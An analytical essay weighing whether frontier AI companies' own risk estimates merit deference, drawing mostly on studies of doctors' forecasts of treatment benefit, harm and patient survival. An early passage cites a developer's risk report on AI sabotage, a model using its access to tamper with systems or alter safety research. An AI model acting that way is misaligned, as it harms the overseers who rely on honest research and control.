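# Should AI Developers' Own Risk Estimates Get Deference? The Evidence from Doctors' Optimism

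## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The few companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, also publish estimates of how dangerous those systems are. An insider, meaning a person who works for one of these companies, may have watched the models in training and know where the safeguards are weak. The insider also has a career, and often shares, that depend on the work going ahead. (An academic AI researcher is an expert but not an insider.) Doctors are in a similar position to insiders when they judge the treatments they give. For decades researchers have compared doctors' judgments with trial results and with what later happened to patients. Their findings bear on how far outsiders should believe a developer's own account of the risk.

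### A verdict that a reader cannot check

A risk report is an AI company's argument about how much risk its own models pose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* in February 2026. The company examined four ways its systems might contribute to a catastrophe. One was sabotage, where a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. For Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from such misaligned actions to be "very low but not negligible".

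Readers of that sentence cannot repeat the audits and monitoring behind it. Outside reviewers can see more of the evidence, but they cannot always share it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers still cannot check the evidence. Publishing it might not have settled the matter, since METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

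The reader has to decide whether to defer, which means adopting another person's estimate, or moving most of the way to it, because of who they are rather than because the reader has checked their reasons. If a reader's own guess at some risk is 10% and the company's is 1%, moving to 2% because the company must know best is deference, while moving to 8% only gives the company's view some weight.

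A reviewer can agree with a developer's estimate without deferring to it. When METR reviewed the part of the February report on automated research, it accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but called the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic does not openly ask for deference. Its president, Daniela Amodei, wrote in the company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that it had made significant progress on its charter, but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

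### One model, or the whole future of AI

People from the same companies also give a very different kind of estimate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A year earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Wilkins' *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, as giving "maybe 20 percent" odds of severe harm from misaligned AI within a year.

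These three numbers are estimates for different events, so their average would not be an estimate for any particular event. Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years. Amodei's is for a bad outcome, but he doesn't specify what kind or by when. Christiano's covers death, enslavement and collateral damage bad enough to end normal life, all within twelve months.

Hubinger's 10% also doesn't contradict his employer's "very low". Anthropic's assessment covers existing models under their current safeguards, while Hubinger's probability of catastrophe covers every model that any developer will build during the decade. Spread evenly over those ten years, his 10% would be about 1% a year for the whole industry. Most of that probability presumably belongs to later systems, because his stated worry is superintelligence, which he thinks Anthropic has no plan to control.

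Both kinds of estimate are hard to score. The individual gives a number, but for an event that can happen only once. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The objection is sound against anyone who treats the 10% as a measurement. It is weaker if the 10% is a report of how unsure a knowledgeable person is, which Axios suggests is often how people inside the labs mean it. The company's verdict of "very low" is hard to score because it gives no number. It might mean one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, and a year without a catastrophe is consistent with both, and even with one in twenty.

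Deferring to these people could therefore make a reader calmer about a particular model or more alarmed about the decade. We need to find out whether insiders tend to err in one direction and, if so, which.

### Does familiarity inform or bias?

There are two rival hypotheses about what closeness to the work does to a person's judgment.

Familiarity with a procedure may help people estimate its risks. A surgeon has seen hundreds of operations and a patient has seen one or none, so the surgeon should know better how the next one will go. If so, practitioners' estimates should be closer to the truth than outsiders' and should improve with years of practice. Their remaining errors should scatter on both sides of the true value.

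Familiarity may instead bias judgment. If so, practitioners' errors should tend in one direction, and the tendency should be stronger in people closer to the work. A surgeon who operates should show it more than a doctor who refers the patient, and an engineer who trains a model more than a professor who reads about it. The bias could go in either direction, since a doctor might overrate a treatment's benefits after using it every day or overrate its harms after treating its complications every day.

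A person can be both better informed and biased, and this is probably the most important case to consider. If doctors' forecasts were reliably twice the true figure, we could halve them and still use them. We can't make such a correction when we don't know the size or direction of the bias.

Evidence that practitioners' estimates lean in one direction is also not enough to show that familiarity with the work is the cause. If outsiders overrate a treatment as much as practitioners do, familiarity has not caused the error. A study that compares doctors' estimates only with the right answer can show that the doctors are wrong, but not that being doctors made them wrong. Showing that requires a comparison group, such as patients, doctors in another specialty, or a risk score, which is a formula that computes a patient's risk from recorded data.

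### Four things that travel with familiarity

Even when a study has a comparison group, people close to the work differ from outsiders in ways unrelated to what they have learned.

A selection effect occurs when a group's views differ from others' because of who joined or left it. People who think an operation is useless seldom train to perform it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post that accused the frontier companies of "gambling with our lives", as Axios reported. A departure like that shifts the average opinion among staff, even though those who remain have learned nothing new. A clean way to separate selection from the effects of the job would be to follow the same people from before they join until after and check whether their estimates change.

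Payment may also affect judgement. A surgeon paid for each operation has more reason to think well of operating than a surgeon on a fixed salary. At AI companies the sums are enormous. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Still, we can't always tell from a financial interest whether a risk estimate is too low or too high. One would expect that much money to favour reassurance, but when Hubinger gave the 10% figure some weeks before the sale, part of the public suspected, fairly or not, that it was "fear marketing", on the theory that a frightening product is a powerful and valuable one. We can learn more by changing how people are paid while keeping their work the same.

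Attachment would exist even if everyone earned the same. A doctor who has spent twenty years perfecting a procedure will find it painful to learn that it does little. Somebody who has publicly warned of disaster for twenty years also has a position to protect, so attachment can keep a risk estimate high as easily as low. Its effect should be strongest when people judge their own work, and weaker when they judge the same work by a colleague.

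The last of the four, which outcomes a person gets to see, is the easiest to overlook. A surgeon whose patients go to a different hospital with their complications may honestly believe there were few. The same thing can happen to a whole company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic's blocking filters for biological weapons did not run on its contractor platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so the gap left no record for reviewers to notice. Anthropic wrote its February verdict on chemical and biological risk during this period, and in August it revised that verdict upward, to "low". Its staff had found no clearly concerning misuse among the chats they reviewed. However experienced they were, the people who wrote the February verdict could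 not have accounted for a gap that nobody at Anthropic knew existed. This sort of error comes from missing information, so showing people the missing outcomes ought to reduce it. Doing so should help much less with an error that comes from payment or attachment.

### One hundred patients

To say how wrong an estimate is, one needs a few measures, and a small invented example is enough to define them.

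In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 20 will have a stroke within five years if untreated, and 15 will if they all take a certain drug. The absolute risk reduction is the fall in a patient's chance of the bad outcome, measured in percentage points. Here the chance falls from 20% to 15%, a reduction of 5 points. The relative risk reduction is that fall as a share of the original risk, which is 5 out of 20, or 25%.

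Suppose healthier people take the same drug, and only 4 in 100 of them would have a stroke without it. If the drug prevents the same share of strokes, 3 in 100 will have one. The relative reduction is still 25%, but the absolute reduction is only 1 percentage point. A doctor who remembers "25%" and mistakes it for percentage points will overestimate the drug's benefit fivefold among the sicker patients and twenty-five-fold among the healthier ones.

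The treating doctor cannot correct this by observing patients more closely. Of the 100 sicker patients on the drug, 85 have no stroke, but 80 of those would have had none without it. The doctor cannot tell these 80 from the 5 whose strokes the drug prevented, so the drug can look more effective than it is. Only a comparison with untreated patients shows how many strokes it prevented.

Suppose next that the doctor forecasts each treated patient's risk, giving half of them 20% and the other half 40%.

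| Doctor's forecast | Patients | Strokes the forecast implies | Strokes that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 3 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 12 |
| All patients | 100 | 30 | 15 |

Calibration is how well stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A simple measure is the calibration ratio, which is the average predicted risk divided by the observed rate. A ratio above 1 means the forecaster overestimated the risk, and a ratio below 1 means the forecaster underestimated it. Here the ratio is 30% divided by 15%, or 2, so this doctor overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

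Discrimination is the ability to give higher risks to the cases that turn out badly. Statisticians measure it with the C-statistic, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the 15 patients who had a stroke with each of the 85 who did not gives 1,275 pairs. The stroke patient got the higher forecast in 564 pairs, and the other patient did in 114. The remaining 597 are ties, which count as half. The C-statistic is (564 + 298.5) / 1,275, or about 0.68, so the doctor is better than chance at telling which patients are in more danger.

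If the doctor now halves every forecast, to 10% and 20%, the calibration ratio becomes exactly 1 and the C-statistic stays at 0.68, because the order of the patients has not changed. A lazy colleague who gives everybody 15% also scores a ratio of 1, with a C-statistic of 0.5. So a forecaster can rank cases well and get the level wrong, or get the average level right and know nothing about individual patients. (The ratio is a blunt tool even for levels. After the halving, the patients with a 10% forecast have strokes at a rate of 6% and those with a 20% forecast at 24%, and the two errors cancel.)

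The same distinction applies to AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company's staff could be right that the risk had risen since the winter even if their estimates were off by a factor of ten both times. Seeing many models side by side is good practice for ranking them by risk, but it is less obvious that it teaches anyone the level of risk, which is what outsiders want to know.

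### Why look to medicine

Nobody can compute a calibration ratio for AI catastrophes, because none have happened. Doctors, by contrast, judge risks and benefits every day, and many of their judgments can be checked within weeks or a few years. Researchers can compare doctors' estimates of what a treatment does with the results of randomised trials, which include the untreated patients a practising doctor never sees. They can also record a doctor's forecast for a particular patient and wait for the outcome.

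Medicine also lets researchers study separately some factors that occur together in AI companies. Some doctors earn fees and others earn salaries. Different specialists recommend different treatments for the same patient. Researchers can give one group of doctors feedback on its results and withhold it from another. The four factors that accompany familiarity can at least be studied in medicine, though how well the findings transfer to frontier AI is a separate question.

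*Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests* (Hoffmann and Del Mar, 2017) reviewed 48 studies that had asked a total of 13,011 clinicians to estimate the effects of medical interventions. Accurate estimates were rare, and the errors ran in both directions. Optimistic errors were more common, with clinicians more often overestimating than underestimating benefits and more often underestimating than overestimating harms. This seems to support the idea that familiarity biases judgement. But the review compared clinicians' estimates with correct answers, and that comparison alone doesn't show whether outsiders would have been more accurate.

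## Clinicians' estimates of benefit and harm compared with trial results

The simplest way to check a doctor's beliefs about a treatment is to ask for a numerical estimate of its benefit or harm and compare it with trial results. For *Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests*, Tammy Hoffmann and Chris Del Mar of Bond University in Australia looked for every study that had done this with clinicians. They searched four databases up to March 2015, screened 8,166 records and kept 48 studies. Twenty of these concerned treatments, twenty medical imaging and eight screening. Clinicians' estimates were judged against the figures that each study's authors had accepted at the time, not against later evidence.

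Only 3 of 28 benefits and 9 of 69 harms had correct estimates from most clinicians. The Rheumatologist lists the three benefits: aspirin reduces strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, statins reduce heart attacks and strokes, and mammography reduces breast cancer deaths.

For some outcomes Hoffmann and Del Mar could also work out the direction of the errors.

| | Most clinicians too optimistic | Most clinicians too pessimistic | No majority error in either direction | Outcomes |
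|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 7 | 2 | 13 | 22 |
| Harm | 20 | 3 | 35 | 58 |

Most clinicians erred in the same direction on 32 of the 80 outcomes, and on 27 of those 32 they were too optimistic. On the other 48, either most clinicians were right or they were split between too high, too low and correct. The summary "doctors overestimate benefits and underestimate harms" therefore makes the results sound much more uniform than they were.

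A tally like this also doesn't measure the size of the errors. O'Reilly's *Clinicians often misestimate interventions' harms, benefits* gives two examples from the review. More than 90% of respondents underestimated the risk of fatal cancer from a bone scan, and more than 60% overestimated how well antibiotics relieve the pain of tonsillitis. Each counts as one outcome, however far off the typical guess was.

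The review also has much more evidence on harm than on benefit. According to Science-Based Medicine, 69% of its 181 outcomes concerned harms and 23% benefits. Many of the studies were about imaging, so radiation probably accounts for a good part of the harms. A cancer caused by a scan appears years later and looks like any other cancer, so the doctor who ordered the scan never learns of it. Doctors could therefore underestimate that harm without being biased in favor of scanning.

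Hoffmann and Del Mar thought their results gave some support to a "therapeutic illusion", an unjustified enthusiasm for treatment among doctors and patients. They also proposed practical causes, including the large number of new trials and the difficulty of applying an average result to one patient. Enthusiasm should push errors in one direction, but ignorance can also do this instead of scattering them.

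### When the right answer is a small number

Only five of the 48 studies included general practitioners (GPs), and none of those GPs worked in the UK. *GPs’ understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions* (Treadwell, Wong and colleagues, 2020) reports an online survey of 443 UK GPs, covering 13 treatments and 17 outcomes. Each question described a fictional patient who resembled the average participant in the relevant trials. The GPs estimated how much a treatment would raise or lower that patient's absolute risk of a given outcome.

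About 11% of the answers fell within one percentage point of the correct figure, and 23% within three points. Most answers (87.7%) were too high, and 8.9% were too low. The GPs overestimated harms as well as benefits, which is unexpected given the earlier review. Treadwell and colleagues suggest that GPs may be unusual among doctors because patients come back to them with their side effects. This is plausible and fits the idea that people's estimates depend on which outcomes they see.

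But the errors could also have a more mechanical explanation. The correct answers averaged only 2.9 percentage points, which left the GPs little room to guess too low and a lot of room to guess too high, and they missed by an average of 17.5 points. A GP who has no idea of the answer and guesses 15% will seem too optimistic about a treatment if the question is about benefit, and too pessimistic if it is about harm.

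Doctors also overestimate small probabilities when the error isn't optimistic, as with a patient's chance of having cancer. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians estimated how likely patients were to have various cancers before any test. Their median estimate was 10% for breast cancer, when the evidence indicated 0.2%, and 5% for cervical cancer, when it indicated 0.01%.

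People tend to overestimate small numbers, so a survey that asks only about small benefits will make doctors look optimistic even if they are merely guessing. That tendency can't explain why most clinicians in the 2017 review underestimated 20 harms, because it would have raised their estimates. Those underestimates are better evidence of a lean towards intervention than the 7 overrated benefits, although clinicians could also underestimate harms such as radiation because they don't see them.

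Nearly 65% of the UK GPs rated their confidence in their answers as low or very low, and only 5% were quite or very confident. More confident GPs tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak (0.275), with confidence accounting for about 8% of the variation in accuracy. Treadwell and colleagues don't blame the GPs for guessing, since clinical guidelines rarely print the absolute figures and a GP would have to find them in the original papers.

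### A 50% chance of preventing a stroke

In *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 542 primary care clinicians in the United States, most of them physicians. One case described a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Without treatment, a patient like this has a 0.4% to 2% chance of a stroke in the next year, but the clinicians' median estimate was 5%.

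The survey then asked respondents what chance they would quote to Mr Miller that warfarin, which prevents blood clots, would prevent a stroke in the next year. The median answer was 50%. Warfarin reduces the absolute risk by between 0.2 and 1 percentage point, so the median answer was at least fifty times too high.

That estimate was also impossible given the clinicians' own earlier answer, because if Mr Miller has a 5% chance of a stroke, no drug can have a 50% chance of preventing one. In all, 70% of the clinicians gave a chance of benefit larger than their own estimate of the untreated risk.

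An obvious explanation is that the clinicians answered in relative terms. Trials show that warfarin prevents 39% to 50% of strokes in patients like Mr Miller. A clinician who writes 50% because they remember that warfarin halves the risk knows the drug well. They have either misread the question or answered a slightly different one, which is how likely warfarin is to prevent a stroke that Mr Miller would otherwise have.

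We can test this by assuming that every answer was relative and calculating the absolute benefit it implies. For warfarin, half of a 5% risk is 2.5 percentage points. The same calculation works for the other three cases in the survey.

| Treatment and period | Median estimate of untreated risk (evidence) | Median "chance of benefit" | Relative reduction (evidence) | Implied absolute reduction, if the answer was relative | Absolute reduction (evidence) |
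|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin for atrial fibrillation, 1 year | 5% (0.4–2%) | 50% | 39–50% | 2.5 points | 0.2–1 points |
| Drugs for mildly raised blood pressure, 5 years | 10% (3–12%) | 30% | 0–28% | 3 points | 0–3.3 points |
| Bisphosphonate for osteoporosis, 5 years | 10% (0.3–1%) | 40% | 20–40% | 4 points | 0.1–0.4 points |
| Statin for mildly raised cholesterol, 5 years | 10% (2–5%) | 20% | 19–33% | 2 points | 0.3–2 points |

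Multiplying two medians gives only a rough estimate, but on this reading the typical clinician was about right on blood pressure drugs and statins. The warfarin answer is two and a half times the top of the evidence range, down from fifty times. The osteoporosis answer is still ten times too high, because clinicians put the risk of a hip fracture at 10% when it is at most 1%. Most of the apparent optimism about the drugs would then come from confusing two kinds of percentage, and much of the rest from overestimating how ill patients would become without them.

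Confusing relative with absolute reduction can't explain every overestimate. Between 38% and 54% of the clinicians, depending on the case, gave a figure above the top of the range for the relative reduction. A quarter of them put warfarin's chance of preventing Mr Miller's stroke at 80% or more. These clinicians overestimated the drug's benefit whichever way they understood the question. Treadwell and colleagues tried to prevent the confusion in their own survey of GPs. They explained what an absolute reduction was and restated each question in terms of 100 similar patients, asking for instance how many would be spared a stroke by five years of treatment. The GPs' answers were still far too high.

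Some respondents may have been expressing a treatment recommendation rather than a probability. A clinician who writes "80%" may partly mean that the patient should take the treatment. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* makes a similar argument about the same group's companion survey on diagnosis. It suggests that a blunt questionnaire may have inflated the doctors' estimates, and that their answers could reflect realistic attitudes to the harms of treating too much or too little.

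Morgan and colleagues also tested clinicians' arithmetic without describing a patient. They asked how many bad outcomes a treatment with a relative risk reduction of 33% would prevent among 100 people, 3% of whom would have a bad outcome without it. The median answer was 2, and the correct answer is 1. The researchers concluded that clinicians understand the principle but don't apply it to familiar treatments. That is fair for the typical respondent, but a quarter of the answers were 20 or more, even though only three people would have had a bad outcome without treatment.

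### The appeal of a large percentage

Senior health officials can also mistake a relative reduction for an absolute one. Morgan and colleagues recall that during the COVID-19 pandemic the head of the US Food and Drug Administration said that 35 out of 100 patients "would have been saved" by treatment with blood plasma. But 35% was the relative reduction, and the absolute reduction was about 3 percentage points.

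Experiments show that the format of trial results can alter what doctors would do. Marcatto, Rolison and Ferrante (2013), in *Communicating clinical trial outcomes*, gave 95 physicians at an Italian hospital one of three descriptions of the same invented trial of a blood pressure drug. One group read that the death rate had fallen from 7.8% to 6.3%. Another read that it had fallen by 20.3%. The third read the 20.3% figure and the 7.8% death rate among patients on routine treatment, which was enough to calculate the absolute reduction.

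Physicians who saw the absolute figures rated the drug's effectiveness at 1.22 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3, while those who saw only the relative figure rated it at 2.07. Supplying the death rate didn't lower the rating, which averaged 2.24 in that group. Willingness to prescribe followed the same pattern.

The effect was larger still in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, which asked GPs to imagine being the patient. Among GPs told that a drug cut the ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, 68% said they would take it, compared with 18% of those told that it raised the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%.

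*Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding* found the opposite effect. Dentists who saw absolute numbers rated a treatment's benefit higher than those who saw the relative reduction, by 1.6 and 0.7 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers were surprised, and doubted that the difference was large enough to matter. The format clearly influences judgment, but we can't assume that absolute numbers will always lower clinicians' ratings of benefit.

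This complicates any claim that being close to a treatment makes doctors favor it. A doctor who reads "20% fewer deaths" in a journal may become too optimistic about the treatment, but so might anyone else who read it.

### Years of practice and the habit of treating

More experienced clinicians gave neither better nor worse estimates. Slightly more than half of Morgan and colleagues' respondents were trainees. The trainees had a median of two years in practice and the other respondents had a median of eleven, but the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly. Treadwell and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in accuracy by age or type of GP post.

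This evidence is weaker than it sounds because each survey was taken at a single point in time, and trainees learn from the practising doctors around them, so they may absorb the same beliefs within months. Comparing the two groups would not reveal an error they share. Still, nine extra years of seeing patients did not visibly correct it. That makes sense if, as with the stroke patients in the earlier worked example, a doctor can't see which patients the drug has saved.

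Clinicians who gave higher estimates of benefit also said they recommended the treatment to more of their own patients, with a correlation of 0.46 for warfarin. Those who answered near the correct 1% for warfarin said they recommended it to roughly 35% of similar patients, compared with roughly 60% for those who answered near the median of 50%. Guidelines generally would not have recommended treatment for the patients in the warfarin and osteoporosis cases.

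Morgan and colleagues take this correlation to mean that inflated estimates may lead to overtreatment. But prescribing a treatment could equally lead doctors to inflate their estimates. A doctor who has prescribed warfarin to hundreds of people has a motive to believe that it helped them, which would produce the same correlation. Doctors answered both questions on one occasion, so the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

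### Do patients do any better?

The most natural comparison group for doctors is patients, who are outsiders to medicine even though they have a great deal at stake.

Hoffmann and Del Mar (2015), in *Patients' expectations of the benefits and harms of treatments, screening, and tests*, had already reviewed 35 studies of 27,323 patients. Most patients overestimated the benefit for 22 of the 34 outcomes with usable data (65%) and underestimated the harm for 10 of 15 (67%). The corresponding figures for clinicians are 32% and 34%. According to Medical Xpress (2014), only one of the patient studies found that most patients underestimated a benefit, and only one found that most overestimated a harm.

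On these counts, clinicians are too optimistic about half as often as patients. But part of the gap may come from what the researchers chose to ask, because the two reviews covered different questions. Fourteen of the patient studies dealt only with screening, and imaging made up a much larger share of the clinician studies.

*Patients' and cardiologists' perceptions of the benefits of percutaneous coronary intervention* (2010) put similar questions to both groups and found an even wider gap. The procedure opens narrowed heart arteries. In patients with stable disease, it relieves chest pain but does not prevent heart attacks or deaths from them. Of 153 patients who had agreed to have their arteries examined and possibly treated, 88% believed the procedure would reduce their risk of a heart attack. Patients were about four times as likely as physicians to believe that it prevented heart attacks.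 Of the 27 cardiologists, 63% correctly said that the benefit was limited to symptoms.

So the specialists, some of whom perform this procedure for a living, were far less optimistic than the people about to undergo it. That counts against the idea that closeness to the work is what inflates estimates, at least when large trials have settled the question and the doctors have read them. (It was a small study at a single hospital.)

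Of the cardiologists who correctly saw no benefit from the procedure in two hypothetical cases, 43% said they would go ahead with it anyway. Someone who looked only at their choices would have overestimated their optimism about the procedure.

### Surgeons, oncologists and the staff of newborn units

In *Adverse Events Following Posterior Lumbar Fusion*, Ondeck, Bohl and colleagues (2018) expected surgeons to play down risk. At a 2016 conference, they asked spine surgeons how often each of 17 complications occurs within 30 days of an operation that joins bones in the lower back. Of the 67 eligible surgeons, 53 replied. The researchers compared their answers with a national registry of 16,589 patients.

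The surgeons overestimated 13 of the 17 complications. They were about right on death and sepsis, and underestimated only hospital readmission (by 1.05 percentage points) and return to the operating room (by 0.9 points). Ondeck and colleagues describe the estimates as close to the registry, since none was off by more than 2.81 points. The errors were larger in relative terms. No complication in the registry had a rate above 5.22%, so the surgeons' estimate for blood clots in the deep veins, which was 2.81 points too high, was at least one and a half times the true rate.

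This may be another case of people overestimating small numbers. The surgeons were also estimating rates for the operation in general, which is more comfortable than estimating how often their own patients suffer. Transplant surgeons seem to have erred in the opposite direction. Treadwell and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which 90% of liver transplant surgeons overestimated how many transplanted livers would still be working after three years.

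Staff who care for very premature babies show the clearest pessimism. Boland, Cheong and colleagues, in *Disparities between perceived and true outcomes of infants born at 23-25 weeks’*, surveyed 165 doctors, nurses and midwives in the Australian state of Victoria in 2020 about babies born 15 to 17 weeks early who receive active treatment. On average, respondents estimated that a baby born at 24 weeks in a specialist centre had a 62% chance of survival, and that a survivor had a 51% chance of major disability. The true figures were 77% and 21%.

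The small-number explanation does not account for these errors, because true values like 77% and 21% left plenty of room to guess too high or too low. Enthusiasm for treatment does not explain them either, because these clinicians provide intensive care themselves and rated its results as much worse than they are.

Working at a specialist centre made no difference to accuracy, which surprised Boland and colleagues. They speculate that this is because separate teams follow up the children, so the staff who cared for them as newborns don't usually see how they turn out. If so, not seeing outcomes distorts clinicians' estimates here, as it may with radiation, but makes them too pessimistic. The errors were also larger than in a similar survey in 2010, although the two surveys asked slightly different questions and only 28% of those invited in 2020 responded.

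Professional role did matter. Paediatricians underestimated survival by 10 percentage points on average, and nurses and midwives by 17. *Health care professionals overestimate the risk for locoregional recurrences* reports a similar pattern in estimates of how likely breast cancer was to return in or near its original site after treatment. All the professions guessed too high on average, GPs by the most (15.0%) and medical oncologists by the least (2.7%). In both studies, some of the people with the most specialised training came closest to the truth, and their training reduced excess pessimism. Specialists also recommend different treatments for the same patient, but those recommendations reflect choices as well as beliefs.

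### Remembering a figure and judging a new risk

Nearly all of these surveys had doctors estimate a number that was already published, which limits any comparison with AI. A GP who doesn't know how many strokes a drug prevents has forgotten a fact or never came across it, and could look it up. Judging a hazard that nobody has measured is a different task, and a doctor might be good at one and poor at the other. The surveys also cover averages for a type of patient rather than forecasts for an individual.

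Brown, de Barra and Earp (2022) argue in *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* that trials themselves tend to exaggerate benefits and miss harms. Roughly half of all trials go unpublished, and trials with favourable results are more likely to be published. One study they cite found that a median of 64% of the adverse events in trial documents were missing from the published reports. If their argument is right, a doctor who quotes the literature perfectly may still be too optimistic, and the UK GPs who overestimated harms relative to trial results may have been less wrong than they appeared. But no plausible correction for these biases would raise the warfarin figure from 1% to 50%.

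Brown and colleagues also cite evidence on judgment when there is no settled answer. It comes from a review of 363 papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which researchers retested practices that doctors had already adopted. The newer practice was no better than the older one in 40% of the papers, and another 22% were inconclusive. Doctors had adopted many of these practices believing they were an improvement. The 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers may be more inclined to retest practices they already doubt.

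A few researchers have asked clinicians to predict a trial's result before publication. In *Wisdom of the Crowd*, Gnanenthiran, Jha and colleagues (2023) collected predictions from 287 people, nearly all of them doctors, in the two weeks before the QUARTET trial's results came out. The trial compared a standard blood pressure drug with a single pill containing very low doses of four drugs.

Respondents' average estimates of benefit were close to the trial results. They expected the four-drug pill to lower systolic pressure (the upper reading) by 6 mmHg more than the standard drug after 12 weeks, and the measured difference was 5. After a year, they expected 7 and the difference was 8. They were much too pessimistic about harm. They predicted that 7% of patients on the standard drug and 11% on the new pill would stop treatment because of side effects, but only 2% and 4% did, a calibration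 ratio of roughly 3 for both groups. Individual answers on side effects varied widely, and respondents split about evenly on whether the new pill would cause more patients to stop.

Doctors may have predicted blood pressure so well because they measure it every day and soon see how it responds to a drug. They rarely count how many patients stop a treatment. The researchers suspect that doctors also remember bad reactions especially well.

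The survey also provides a small test of how closeness to the research affects predictions. Respondents who had worked on blood pressure trials predicted that the new pill would have an advantage of 9 mmHg at 12 weeks, while other respondents predicted 6 and the actual figure was 5. They were also less likely than others to overestimate the risk of blood pressure falling too low. Respondents with trial experience were therefore more optimistic about both benefit and harm, which made their predictions less accurate for the benefit but more accurate for the harm. The respondents were volunteers from mailing lists, and the pill combined four drugs that doctors already knew well, so their task was quite different from predicting an unfamiliar danger.

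## Doctors' forecasts compared with what happened to their patients

A doctor who forecasts what will happen to a particular patient can't recall the answer from a published figure, because nobody knows it yet. Researchers have studied such forecasts mostly among doctors who refer dying patients to hospices and among surgeons around the time of an operation. The referring doctors were usually too optimistic, while the surgeons were usually too pessimistic about deaths but too optimistic about some other results of their work.

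### How long a dying patient has left

For *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (2000), Christakis and Lamont followed patients who entered five Chicago hospice programmes over 130 days in 1996. As soon as a hospice reported an admission, they telephoned the referring doctor and asked for a best guess at how long the patient would live. They then waited to learn when the patient died. The doctors gave these guesses to researchers, not patients, so they had little reason to soften them.

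The analysis covered 468 patients and 343 doctors. Christakis and Lamont called a forecast accurate if the patient's actual survival was within a third of the predicted time. By that standard, 20% of the forecasts were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. When errors of up to a factor of two were allowed, only 34% were accurate and 55% were still too optimistic.

The study's best-known figure, that doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3, makes them sound worse than they were. It is the average of each patient's ratio of predicted to actual survival, and overestimates raise that average more than equivalent underestimates lower it. If one doctor predicts 60 days for a patient who lives 2, and another predicts 2 days for a patient who lives 60, the errors are equal and opposite, but the ratios are 30 and 0.03, which average about 15. The median patient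 in Chicago lived 24 days. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) gives the median forecast as 77 days, so "about three times too long" is a fairer description of the typical error.

Dividing the doctors' forecasts by three would correct their overall level, but not how badly they ranked patients. Their correlation with actual survival was 0.28, so they accounted for about 8% of the variation in survival. Colin Murray Parkes, a psychiatrist who had run an early study of the same kind, wrote in a commentary printed with the paper that halving all the predictions would have made them only marginally more accurate.

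White and colleagues reviewed 42 studies containing more than 12,000 survival forecasts. When clinicians chose from options such as "days", "weeks" or "months", they were correct between 23% and 78% of the time, depending on the study. When they gave a specific length of time, they usually overestimated. Across the pooled studies, the typical forecast was 44 days, compared with actual survival of 25 days, although White and colleagues advise caution because the studies differed so much. Forecasts in newer studies are no more accurate than those in the oldest, according to *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care*.

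The optimism seems to depend on how little time the patient has left. In all nine studies in the review where the median patient lived less than a month, the median forecast was too long. In the seven where the median patient lived longer, three forecasts were too long, three were slightly too short, and one was a range with the truth inside it. (This count omits a study whose predicted and actual figures the review seems to print the wrong way round, since it describes the same doctors elsewhere as too optimistic.)

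Patients at an earlier stage of illness fit the same pattern. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists made forecasts for 200 patients, whose median survival was 7.6 months. The oncologists underestimated survival in 43.5% of cases and overestimated it in 23%. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked oncologists in Sydney to estimate, for each patient, how long the worst-off 10%, the middle and the best-off 10% of similar patients would live. The 102 patients had a median survival of 12 months, and the forecasts were well calibrated. For instance, 10% of the patients died sooner than their worst-case estimate.

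Part of the explanation is that short survival times, like the small benefits in the surveys, leave little room to guess too low. Another part may be that researchers who ask for a forecast when patients enter a hospice are sampling people who have just got worse faster than anyone expected. Julia Smith, the medical director of a hospice, wrote in a second commentary on the Chicago study that most patients arrive during rapid physical change and often in a crisis.

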